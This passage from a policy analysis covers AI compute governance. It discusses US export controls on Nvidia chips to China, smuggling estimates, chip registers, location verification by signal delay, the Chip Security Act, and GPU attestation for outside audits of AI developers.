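A government with authority over a vendor may not use it consistently. Nvidia's chief executive at the time, Jensen Huang, lobbied for months for permission to sell the H200 to China, arguing that keeping American chipmakers out could help their Chinese competitors, and the Trump administration agreed to the sales. Chip policy also became part of a wider trade deal. According to The Business Times' *Trump hails ‘great’ ties with Xi, downplays Nvidia scandal*, the 2025 truce between Washington and Beijing included an understanding that the US would hold off on new technology curbs in exchange for a steady supply of critical minerals.

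Legal authority can also be uncertain. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, used to advise that its rules didn't cover renting out computing power, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had supported a bill to extend its powers to remote access, apparently because it thought it needed a new law. BIS issued a rule on remote access in November 2026 without such a law.

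However, Nvidia's official shipments have stopped when Washington has given it a clear order. The premise therefore holds for a government's power over a vendor in its own jurisdiction. It is weaker if it depends on the government keeping to one policy for long, and it doesn't apply to Huawei, which answers to Beijing.

### What concentration adds to the other properties

Suppose that fifty companies in twenty countries designed AI chips and fifty foundries made them. Training a frontier model would still take a large, power-hungry building full of chips. Some of the case for compute governance would survive:

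| Property | What remains without concentrated supply | What a few suppliers add |
|---|---|---|
| Detectability | Satellite images and power use still reveal large data centers | Sales records give a government a place to start looking |
| Excludability | A cloud company can still disconnect a customer | One government can cut off a whole country |
| Quantifiability | Inspectors can still count the chips at a site | A known production total reveals when chips are missing |

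The production total matters for a chip register, one of the policies that Sastry and colleagues discuss. An inspector who finds 50,000 chips in a data center can't tell whether the owner has another 50,000 elsewhere. Records of every chip that left the factory would help, and they are easier to check when there are few factories. It would also be very hard to build a secret factory that could make nearly state-of-the-art chips.

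Concentration matters most when governments want to cut off a country's supply of chips. If ten equal-sized designers supplied the world and nine refused to sell to China, the tenth could maintain China's 5% share of the world's AI computing power with about half its output. So an embargo can fail even when suppliers with 90% of the market take part. If all ten designers used the same foundry, the foundry's home government could enforce the embargo by stopping production for the designer that kept selling. For an embargo, TSMC's near-monopoly in manufacturing may matter more than Nvidia's two-thirds share of design.

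Some policies depend little on concentrated chip design. A rule requiring cloud companies to identify large customers depends on how many cloud companies there are, and would work much the same if they bought their chips from fifty designers.

### The export controls on China

US controls on AI chips for China are the largest test so far of the claim that a government can govern AI through its suppliers. They began in 2022 with chips including the A100 and H100. In October 2023, BIS extended the controls to chips shipped to third countries for entities headquartered in China or Macau. In April 2025, the US government stopped exports of the H20, Nvidia's weaker chip for China. It agreed that summer to license the chip again, but sales barely resumed.

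The effect on Nvidia's sales was quick. The H20 had made up about 12% of Nvidia's data-center revenue in the quarter that ended in April 2025. Over the following year, Huawei became China's leading source of AI computing power, which Epoch AI attributes to the pause in official Nvidia exports. That ranking is based on the chips' rated performance, which may differ from what users get in practice.

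#### The H200

Trump changed policy in December 2025, after a summit with Xi Jinping, and said Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports that on 15 January 2026 a new BIS rule replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review of applications for the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips. The rule limited shipments to China and Macau to half the quantity sold to American customers for domestic use, and it required an independent laboratory in the United States to test the chips and buyers to meet screening requirements. A 25% tariff applied to chips that passed through the United States on their way to China.

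Washington approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. But by then Beijing was restricting imports to encourage its companies to buy domestic chips. On 14 July, Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*).

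The first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent under Chinese import licenses came in August. Each company's American license was thought to cover up to 100,000 chips, but most of those chips had to stay outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). By early November, several large internet companies had received about 10,000 chips each. Another 600,000 were in Hong Kong without permission to enter the mainland, according to two anonymous sources quoted in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*.

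Measured in H100e, that stockpile of 600,000 H200s would add about 60% to the computing power that Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025. The number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in sales of licensed Hopper products to China for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, enough to buy fewer than 100,000 H200s at $25,600 each. Nvidia may have booked other sales earlier or not yet booked them, or the anonymous sources may have the number wrong.

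The $2.4 billion was about 2% of Nvidia's data-center revenue for the quarter. On 17 November, Colette Kress, by then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company was no longer shipping these chips to China and had left them out of its sales guidance. She gave no reason. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, said China had largely refused deliveries even before Nvidia stopped, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026).

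#### Rented chips in other countries

A Chinese company that couldn't import the best chips could often rent them. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips, as data centers there supplied computing power to Chinese customers. The 2023 rule didn't expressly mention these rentals, and companies commonly treated them as legal.

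BIS (2026) announced a rule against this practice on 15 November, and it took effect four days later. Exporters now need a license if they know that their chips will go to a data center, anywhere in the world, that gives companies with headquarters in China, or in other countries under a US arms embargo, access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). TPP multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second:

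TPP of one H100 = 1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives a similar figure of about 750. That is equivalent to around 300 of the newer B200s, or just over four NVL72 racks, so the limit is low enough to affect fairly small clusters. It also applies to linked data centers together, which partly addresses compute structuring.

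Under the rule, a foreign data center needs authorization to start using already installed chips for restricted customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Operators that already serve such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license. The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes an exclusion for buyers with American headquarters if the exporter reports the transaction.

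The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the new rules might cut Nvidia's data-center revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the following year. If that is roughly right, the rules affected sales several times larger than licensed sales to China, which were running at less than $10 billion a year. The forecast probably also includes sales unrelated to China in the five newly restricted countries. Kress expected no effect on total revenue because other customers were waiting for the same chips.

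Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, but China's account of the meeting didn't mention chips. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that Trump had suggested allowing sales of Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. China's commerce ministry promised countermeasures to the remote-access rule without naming any. At the start of December 2026, Nvidia's forecast included no licensed Hopper sales to China, operators abroad were still within their 90 days, and the trade truce was due to expire on 10 January.

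### Whether the controls met their aims

The controls were meant to limit China's access to processors for advanced AI and military uses. China's share of the world's computing power, just over 5% and falling, is some evidence that they worked. But the share would also have fallen if Chinese companies had bought freely and American hyperscalers had bought faster. The figure also leaves out chips rented abroad.

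Prices are better evidence of scarcity. By the end of October 2026, an unofficial seller in mainland China was offering a server with eight H200s for more than 6 million yuan, or about $900,000, according to CNA. That was roughly three times the price a year earlier. Eight H200s cost about $205,000 at Epoch AI's average price, and the rest of the server costs far less than the difference. If smugglers could bring in as many chips as buyers wanted, competition between them should have pushed the price down. But much of the increase came after the US had relaxed its rules on the H200, so China's import restrictions and rising demand must also have contributed.

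Nobody has a reliable count of the chips smuggled into China. Grunewald and Fist estimate that over 100,000 were smuggled in 2024, enough to equip a frontier developer but few compared with legal sales elsewhere. For 2025, Epoch AI cites reports of smuggled shipments worth at least several billion dollars, or at least tens of thousands of chips. It doubts that smuggling could reach the millions of chips that China would need to close much of the gap with American hyperscalers.

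Chinese companies have also ordered chips that fall below the limits. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent placed orders for over 3 million units of the RTX Pro 5500, an Nvidia graphics card weak enough to comply with US rules, according to a Reuters report cited by CNA. The orders had a combined list price of over $35 billion, more than fourteen times Nvidia's licensed Hopper sales to China in the quarter to October. Even if many of these orders are never delivered, a control based on chip performance leaves determined buyers with other chips to buy.

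#### Huawei's protected market

The restrictions gave Huawei customers it would have struggled to win from Nvidia. Mujtaba reports in *Huawei Is The Biggest Winner In China’s AI Market After NVIDIA Pullout* that Nvidia still had 55% of China's AI chip market in 2025, but that Huawei's share was forecast to reach 60% in 2026. The article also cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that China's market will be worth $67 billion in 2030, with Chinese companies supplying 86% of it. Sastry and colleagues warned in 2024 that export restrictions would strengthen China's incentive to build a supply chain without American involvement.

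Selling more chips hasn't made Huawei an equal competitor. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese data-center chips lag those of Nvidia and AMD by five to ten years. Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese chips as buggy and poorly documented, and expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training for at least the next few years. Beijing's policy suggests much the same, since officials reportedly told companies they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training but should use Chinese processors for inference. SemiAnalysis expected the supply of high-bandwidth memory to become the limit on Huawei's production.

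The Council on Foreign Relations uses Huawei's weakness to argue for keeping the export controls. It says that even if Huawei increased its production a hundredfold by 2027, it would make less than half of Nvidia's output. A hundredfold increase on Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's 2025 output would be 53 million H100e, about six times what Nvidia sold that year, so the Council seems to have started from a much lower figure. The Commerce Department's count of 200,000 chips would be low enough to make the claim plausible. The Council also says that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would have given China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. This is easier to accept, because by Epoch AI's estimate, three million H200s would equal more than five years of Huawei's output at its 2025 rate.

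It is hard to say how much US controls contributed to China's turn to domestic chips, because Beijing wanted its own chip industry anyway and kept Nvidia's chips out in 2026 even when Washington was willing to allow their sale. American restrictions probably sped up the change by making Nvidia an unreliable supplier. They also made Beijing's policy easier to carry out, because companies that had already lost access to the best Nvidia chips had less to give up. Washington was able to end most of Nvidia's official sales to China within a quarter in 2025, but changing US rules in 2026 wasn't enough to restore them.

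This weakens any plan to use access to chips as a bargaining tool. For example, a government could offer chips to developers abroad in return for accepting safety tests. The offer is less attractive once those developers have adapted their software to Huawei's hardware, and useless if their own government blocks the import.

The controls limited which chips Chinese developers could get, but did not require them to test their models or open their records to anyone. The case therefore supports the fourth premise only in a narrow form. Cutting off a dominant vendor's sales changed how much computing power Chinese developers had and whose chips they used, but this is not evidence that orders to a vendor can make a developer more careful with the chips it has.

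## Controls that depend on the chip vendor's cooperation

Export controls work at the point of sale. After that, a government that wants to know where a chip is, or to stop certain uses of it, usually needs help from the company that designed it. Nvidia's GPUs normally accept only firmware (the low-level software that runs a chip) that Nvidia has digitally signed, so a regulator can't add a function to them without Nvidia's help.

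Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers proposed building such functions into AI chips in *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. They argue that export controls have to be very broad to work by themselves, and that broad controls cost American firms sales and push foreign buyers toward supply chains without American parts. If officials could verify a chip's location, they could allow more sales. The research organization RAND examined similar functions the same year in *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*. According to a 2024 WIRED article on CNAS's website, Nvidia's training chips already came with secure cryptographic modules, which provided some of the groundwork.

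### Sales records and chip registers

A chip register lists each accelerator's serial number and owner, and sellers report every transfer. It requires no new technology in the chip. CNAS (2025) suggests that BIS could begin by using its existing powers to require notice of each export, re-export and change of ownership of a controlled chip. BIS could use those notices to track a GPU after it leaves the server maker, which Nvidia often can't do from its own order records.

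A register is only as reliable as the reports that go into it. US authorities are criminally investigating Megaspeed, a data-center company in Singapore, over suspected smuggling of Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed says it complies with export law. Nvidia says it stopped all sales to Megaspeed in June 2025. Malaysian trade records show that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 processors in November 2025, according to Bloomberg reporting summarized in Freedom Bunker's *He Wants This To Go Fast* (2026). Bloomberg also reported that Nvidia's disclosures to the US government left out about 50,000 of the chips it had sold to Megaspeed.

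Other companies could have resold the chips imported in November. But a register built on Nvidia's reports alone would have missed those imports, so the register needs a second source, such as customs data or a check on the chips themselves.

### Locating a chip by signal delay

A regulator can check roughly where a chip is by timing its replies. Researcher Erich Grunewald describes the method in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A trusted "landmark" server at a known location sends a signal to the chip, the chip sends back its authenticated identity, and the server measures the delay.

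Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond, and no signal can travel faster. The signal has to go out and come back, so each millisecond of delay allows for at most 150 km of distance:

maximum distance = 300 km per millisecond × round-trip time ÷ 2

Suppose a company says its GPU is in Kuala Lumpur, and the nearest landmark server is in Singapore, about 310 km away. Light in optical fiber travels about 200 km per millisecond, so the round trip takes at least 3.1 milliseconds. Network equipment and the chip's own processing might bring the total to 6 milliseconds. No signal can travel faster than light in a vacuum, which covers about 300 km per millisecond, so a 6-millisecond round trip means the GPU is within 900 km of the server, whatever route the signal took. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is almost 2,000 km from Singapore, and a reply from there would take at least 13 milliseconds,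 so the GPU is not in China.

Detours, congestion and slow software can only add to the delay, which makes a chip look farther away than it is. An owner can delay a reply but can't make it travel faster than light. If the GPU in Kuala Lumpur took 20 milliseconds to answer, the limit would be 3,000 km. That range includes southern China, so the regulator would have to investigate further, even though the GPU was where it should be.

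The method has little room for error near a border. Hanoi is roughly 130 km from China, so to show it was not in China, a GPU there would have to respond to a server in the same city in less than 0.9 milliseconds, including the time the chip takes to prepare its reply.

The chip also signs its reply with a secret key stored inside it, a form of attestation, so that another computer near the server cannot answer in its place. If someone copied that key to another device, the measured distance would no longer be evidence of where the original chip is.

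*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) with CNAS, estimates that a software-only scheme would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Engineers have demonstrated the method on H100s, as Dorsey notes in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (2026), which argues for a law requiring it. Google uses something similar to protect its TPUs from theft, according to two sources in a Reuters report cited in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*.

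A regulator learns little from the check about chips that are still in a warehouse or on a ship. A smuggled GPU that never contacts the server also gives no location, and the regulator will notice that it is missing only if the GPU is listed in a register. IAPS therefore recommends using the check and a register together. Its *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* suggests following up on anomalies with video or on-site inspections, but warns that an owner could stage a video or generate one with AI.

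### Licenses that expire

Offline licensing would disable misplaced chips, which location checks only detect. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Minimal Firmware-Based Design* (2024) describes a mechanism that disables a chip unless it has an up-to-date license from a regulator. The regulator would sign a license for one particular chip, the owner would load it, and the firmware would let the chip run until the license expired. The chip wouldn't need a constant connection to the regulator. According to the paper, a firmware update could potentially add a minimal version to existing chips within a year, if they have certain fairly common security features.

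The length of a license determines how long a stolen GPU keeps working. With 90-day licenses, a GPU stolen at a random moment would work for another 45 days on average. Thirty-day licenses would cut that to 15 days but triple the number of renewals, and a clerical error in any renewal could shut down a lawful data center.

A regulator could also make renewal depend on where the chip is or who is using it, an option in the Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman, has pursued a version of this since May 2025, when he told Reuters he wanted rules to keep unlicensed chips from booting.

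### Limits on linking chips

The Playbook also proposes selling AI chips in fixed sets and restricting bandwidth between chips to prevent unauthorized training. Each chip in a fixed set can exchange data at full speed only with the others in that set.

Suppose the set holds 256 H100s, which can perform about 2 × 10²³ operations in a month. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would take them almost 42 years. Their owner could still run trained models for customers.

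This limit works without anyone having to know where the chips are or renew anything, though distributed training could weaken it. It would also make the chips useless to a lawful buyer who wanted a large cluster, which is a reason to apply it only to exports to certain countries.

Fixed sets build a single rule into the hardware. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose a more general mechanism, flexHEG, with international agreements in mind. A separate processor beside the accelerator would check each computation against a set of rules, such as a limit on its size, and block it if it broke one. Governments could change the rules later without replacing the hardware. The processor would need protection that even a sophisticated attacker could not get past without permanently disabling the chip.

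FlexHEG is much harder to build than a location check because it needs a new processor and a tamper-proof enclosure, which a software update can't add. Location checks rely on security features in current GPUs, and engineers can add the rest in software. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) makes a similar distinction, linking location verification to existing export controls and offline licensing to future scenarios.

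### How much of the world's computing power Nvidia could reach

Because the stock of AI chips is growing so fast, a feature that appears only in new chips can spread quickly. If the stock grows by a factor of g each year and nobody retires any chips, the chips sold in a given year make up 1 − 1/g of the stock at the end of it. For a feature in every new Nvidia chip, the share of the world's computing power covered after n years is:

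coverage = Nvidia's share of new computing power × (1 − 1/gⁿ)

Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that computing capacity had grown 3.3 times a year since 2022 (Emberson, *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds*). On 29 October, Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You reported in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* that the computing power sold each quarter had grown more slowly, by about 2.5 times a year since 2024. The table uses both rates and Nvidia's 65% share of 2025 sales.

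| Yearly growth | New chips' share of the stock after one year | Covered after one year | Covered after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 times | 70% | 45% | 59% |
| 2.5 times | 60% | 39% | 55% |

An estimate based on 2025 sales of 13.7 million H100e and a year-end stock of 20 million falls between the two. If sales grew to 2.5 times that level in 2026, they would reach 34 million H100e, or 63% of the total stock at the end of that year. A feature in every Nvidia chip sold in 2026 would then cover 41% of the total stock.

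These figures assume that Nvidia includes the feature from the start, that its share stays at 65%, and that owners can't switch the feature off. A change to the silicon could take years. A firmware update could be faster than the table shows, because it could also reach older chips. Nvidia's chips make up about two-thirds of the existing stock, but an update would cover all of them only if every owner installed it.

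A law could cover more computing power than Nvidia's cooperation alone. Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon supplied about 97% of the five largest designers' computing power in late 2025. If all four built a feature into their new chips, it would cover 58% to 68% of the stock after one year.

A rule that applied only to exported chips would cover much less. If a quarter of Nvidia's new computing power went abroad, the rule would reach only 10% to 11% of the world's stock in its first year. That may be enough to catch smugglers, who mostly divert chips after export. But the rule would do little to help monitor American developers, who presumably train most of their models in the United States.

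### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the bill would have required advanced AI chips to have security mechanisms before export, possibly including regular location checks, and required exporters to report credible evidence of diversion. Eight House members from both parties introduced a version on 15 May, Reuters reported in *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025).

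The bill soon caused trouble for Nvidia in China. On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 contained back doors. The regulator cited calls in Congress for tracking functions in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had any back doors, and in August its chief security officer wrote on the company's blog that building back doors or kill switches into chips "would be a gift to hackers".

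CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a campaign page supporting the bill, replies that Nvidia is objecting to something the bill doesn't require. It quotes a clause under which nothing in the bill requires mechanisms that may hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". The clause seems to settle Nvidia's objection for location checks. It also means that the Act would not mandate expiring licenses or cluster limits, since both restrict what a chip can do.

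The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). By then its requirements had become fairly light. Companies' existing security practices could count as compliance, and the Commerce Secretary could waive some provisions to protect American competitiveness.

Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the committee's text, which gives the Commerce Department a year to require a security mechanism for exported chips. The department could choose periodic on-site audits instead of location signals. Rehman, who says she has no legal background, objects that "periodic" audits need not be random, so an owner could move chips before the auditors arrived. Arms inspectors face the same problem, which is a good reason to prefer surprise visits.

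The need for better tracking looks stronger than it did when the bill appeared. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates, with 90% confidence, that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e into China by the end of 2025. The median, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total computing power. Much of the range is estimated smuggling that nobody has detected, but indictments and investigative reporting alone point to nearly 300,000. Nvidia told MIT Technology Review in October 2026 that the diversion found so far was insignificant compared with the capacity China already had, which is hard to reconcile with even the low end of Epoch AI's range.

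By November 2026, the Senate had put the Act into its version of the annual defense bill, but The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that the White House had not endorsed it. The Megaspeed case increased pressure for the Act that month. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November, after reports about his relationship with a former Megaspeed executive, and returned 11 days later.

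Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on 3 December the last lawmaker whose consent the Act needed agreed to include it in the final defense package. This version would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Congress had not yet passed the package, but it has passed one every year for half a century.

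### Nvidia's own tracking software

Nvidia's position on whether it could track its chips changed. In 2025 it told congressional staff that locating chips would require entirely new technology, which would be easy to fool, former staffers told Semafor. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the bill's mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

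Foster, however, says Nvidia's representatives told him in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this", but never put this in writing, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment on his account.

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool, which the company announced in December 2025 and made generally available in May 2026, supports Foster's position. The owner installs an open-source program that sends data from the server to an Nvidia cloud service, as TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) explains. The tool works with Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs, and it can cryptographically verify the identity of Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs. It estimates location partly from communication delays, according to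 EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

On 30 November 2026, three days before its CEO, Jensen Huang, appeared at a Senate hearing, Nvidia said it would require neoclouds (smaller AI-focused clouds) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the tool was then monitoring more than 100,000 data-center GPUs. That is under 1.5% of the 7 million Hopper and Blackwell GPUs that Nvidia had shipped outside China by October 2025, a total that excludes the following year's sales.

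Nvidia announced no timetable for the requirement and, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, no penalties for breaking it. The tool also reports to Nvidia first, so US officials who use it to audit Nvidia's customers still depend on Nvidia.

### The case for and against relying on one vendor

The main advantage of working through a dominant vendor is speed, as the November requirement shows. Nvidia could make tracking a condition of sale without waiting for Congress, and buyers who need its GPUs have good reason to accept. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at an American server company with operations in Malaysia, told Martin that his firm would adopt the tool if it helped customers get approval. One engineering team can also develop a feature for most of the world's new computing power.

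The same uniformity means that one flaw could affect all those chips. If someone defeats a location check, the regulator loses information but lawful users can keep working. A flaw in a licensing system could be much worse, letting unlicensed chips run or stopping licensed ones in data centers around the world. *The threat of on-chip AI hardware controls* raises a related concern that whoever controls such a mechanism may be able to monitor how people use their chips or shut the chips down remotely. Nvidia's objection to kill switches is therefore a serious argument against mandatory licensing, but a weak one against a location check.

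Foreign buyers may also turn away from chips that are subject to US government control. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), by a former congressman, compares the proposed chip laws to a 1998 law that put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. He voted for that law and now thinks it encouraged foreign manufacturers to sell satellites without American parts. He also points out that Huawei shipped 572,000 accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier.

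Huawei's growth can't be a reaction to mandatory tracking, because no tracking law was in force, and Beijing was restricting Nvidia imports for its own reasons. The summons over the H20 is better evidence for his argument, because a mere proposal in Congress led a foreign regulator to question a chip already on the market. Buyers in friendlier countries may care less, especially if the mechanism reports only which country a chip is in and buyers can inspect the software.

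The vendor can also use its position to weaken the rules. In January 2026, US officials drafting terms for H200 exports to China wanted sellers to identify their cloud customers and vet anyone buying more than a few thousand chips. Nvidia's top lawyer called the cloud-customer requirement a deal-killer, and the company pushed to raise the vetting threshold to tens of thousands of chips, according to a Semafor report reposted by Freedom Bunker. BIS said it routinely works with companies on license conditions. But if only one company makes the product, officials have few others to ask whether a condition is practical.

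Nvidia could have a good deal of influence over how the Act works, although the Act's progress through Congress shows that the company doesn't have a complete veto. The committee's text requires tracking only "to the maximum extent practicable", using techniques that are feasible when the law takes effect. Nvidia knows more than anyone about what is feasible on its chips. One former staffer told Semafor that a congressional committee had spent six months correcting what the company had told other offices.

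## What hardware can prove to an outside auditor

A location check shows where a chip is. Hardware can also provide some evidence of what an AI developer's chips have been doing, which is mostly what an auditor needs to know.

| Developer's claim | Evidence from hardware | What the auditor still needs |
|---|---|---|
| A training run stayed under a compute limit | The number of chips and hours, which give an upper limit | Training records, for a closer figure |
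| No undeclared training run took place | Inspections of randomly chosen chips, or taps on a cluster's network | A complete list of chips |
| Customers get the model that the auditor examined | A signed fingerprint of the model, or recomputed answers | A trusted copy of the model, for recomputation |
| A test score came from the stated model | A signed record that links the model, the test and the score | A judgment on whether the test was a good one |
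| The model is safe enough to release | Very little | Access to the model, staff and documents |

An auditor can calculate an upper limit on a training run's compute from the number of chips and the run's length, but the true figure can be far lower. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a training run that used 48 H100s for 27.8 days. At about 10¹⁵ operations per second each, the chips could have performed 1.2 × 10²³ operations, but they performed only about 5% of that because the developers had given up speed to make the run easier to check. Standard software reached 27% on the same number of chips. An auditor who knew only the number of chips and the dates could show that the run stayed under 10²⁴ operations, but couldn't distinguish it from one that used five times as much compute.

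Hardware evidence mostly can't show whether a model is safe to release. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) distinguishes black-box access, where an auditor can only send a model inputs and study the outputs, from white-box access to its inner workings. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum because it gives the auditor concrete evidence about the system. Even full access to a model doesn't show what its developers knew. An internal document might show that engineers found a dangerous behavior and left it out of their report, which chips don't record. Hardware evidence is useful for the narrower task of confirming that the model the auditor examined is the one the company trained and sells.

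### Attestation on an Nvidia GPU

Recent Nvidia data-center GPUs can run work inside an enclave, a protected environment whose memory the server's owner can't read or alter. The industry calls this confidential computing. A remote customer can use attestation to check the enclave before trusting it. Nvidia publishes few details, so *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs much of the process on an H100, partly by intercepting messages between the chip and its driver. The steps below follow that paper, except for the fresh challenge, which is a standard part of attestation.

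1. During manufacture, Nvidia burns a secret device key into the GPU. Every GPU has a different one, and only a security processor inside the chip can read it.
2. When the GPU starts, it measures its firmware by computing a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the firmware. It combines its secret with some of these measurements to derive a second key, the attestation key.
3. The verifier, a program in the customer's virtual machine, collects a chain of five certificates. The chain runs from Nvidia's root certificate down to the attestation key, and each certificate vouches for the one below it. The verifier also asks an Nvidia service whether Nvidia has revoked any of them.
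4. The verifier sends a fresh challenge, a random number that it has never used before. The GPU has to include the number in its reply, so nobody can replay a recording from before the firmware changed.
5. The GPU assembles a report with 64 measurement records and signs it with the attestation key.
6. The verifier checks the signature, downloads Nvidia's reference values for that firmware and driver, and compares them with the report. A mismatch means that the GPU isn't in the expected state.

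Nvidia is the root of trust for attestation on its GPUs. It burns the key into the chip, issues the root certificate, decides which certificates to revoke, signs the firmware and publishes the reference values. If Nvidia signed firmware that misreported the chip's activity and published a matching reference value, every check would pass. Nvidia is unlikely to do that because it has so much to lose, but an auditor couldn't rule it out from the attestation alone, and most of the code is closed-source.

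*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) recommends open-source roots of trust, so that people who don't trust a chip's designer can check the design for back doors. At the time, Nvidia, AMD, Google and Microsoft had agreed to adopt one called Caliptra. An open design would let outsiders inspect part of the mechanism, but Nvidia would presumably still issue the certificates.

The GPU's report identifies the chip, its firmware and its driver, but not the AI model running on it. Evidence about the software in the virtual machine comes from the CPU. On the Blackwell servers in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), a verifier combines Nvidia's report with a signed statement from an Intel processor, so the auditor has to trust Intel as well.

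According to *The Serialized Bridge* (2026), a customer using a server with B300 GPUs also can't yet get attested evidence of the software that manages the links between GPUs or of how that software routes data. An auditor would need that evidence to determine whether a group of GPUs worked together on one large training run.

Researchers have demonstrated physical attacks on the kind of protections that attestation relies on, so attestation is weaker evidence when the company under audit keeps the hardware in its own building. Shavit proposes inspecting chips in person as well, because most such attacks damage the chip in ways that are hard to hide.

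### What other vendors offer

According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), Nvidia had the only accelerator enclave coming into wide use in September 2025. AMD and Amazon had well-established enclaves, but for CPUs. AMD's SEV-SNP often protects the CPU side of an Nvidia system, and Gu and colleagues used it for their H100 tests. Amazon's Nitro Enclaves protect virtual machines in its cloud.

Google's best-documented contribution is OpenTitan, an open-source root of trust, which can help a chip start securely and identify itself. An auditor of a TPU would also need signed evidence about the software and model that ran on it. All three companies may have extended their protections since 2025.

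Even with identical technology, some vendors would be less independent than others. Nvidia usually sells the GPU to another company, which then owns the data center. If Amazon offered full attestation for Trainium, the certificate chain would presumably end at a key held by Amazon, which also owns the data center. For a Gemini model trained on TPUs, the chain would end at a key held by Google, the developer's parent company, so the auditor would be relying on Google to vouch for its own model.

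### Running a test inside an enclave

Developers often don't want to give auditors a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because anyone with a copy could run the model. Auditors often don't want to give developers the test questions, because developers could train the model on them. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a prototype that keeps both the weights and the questions secret.

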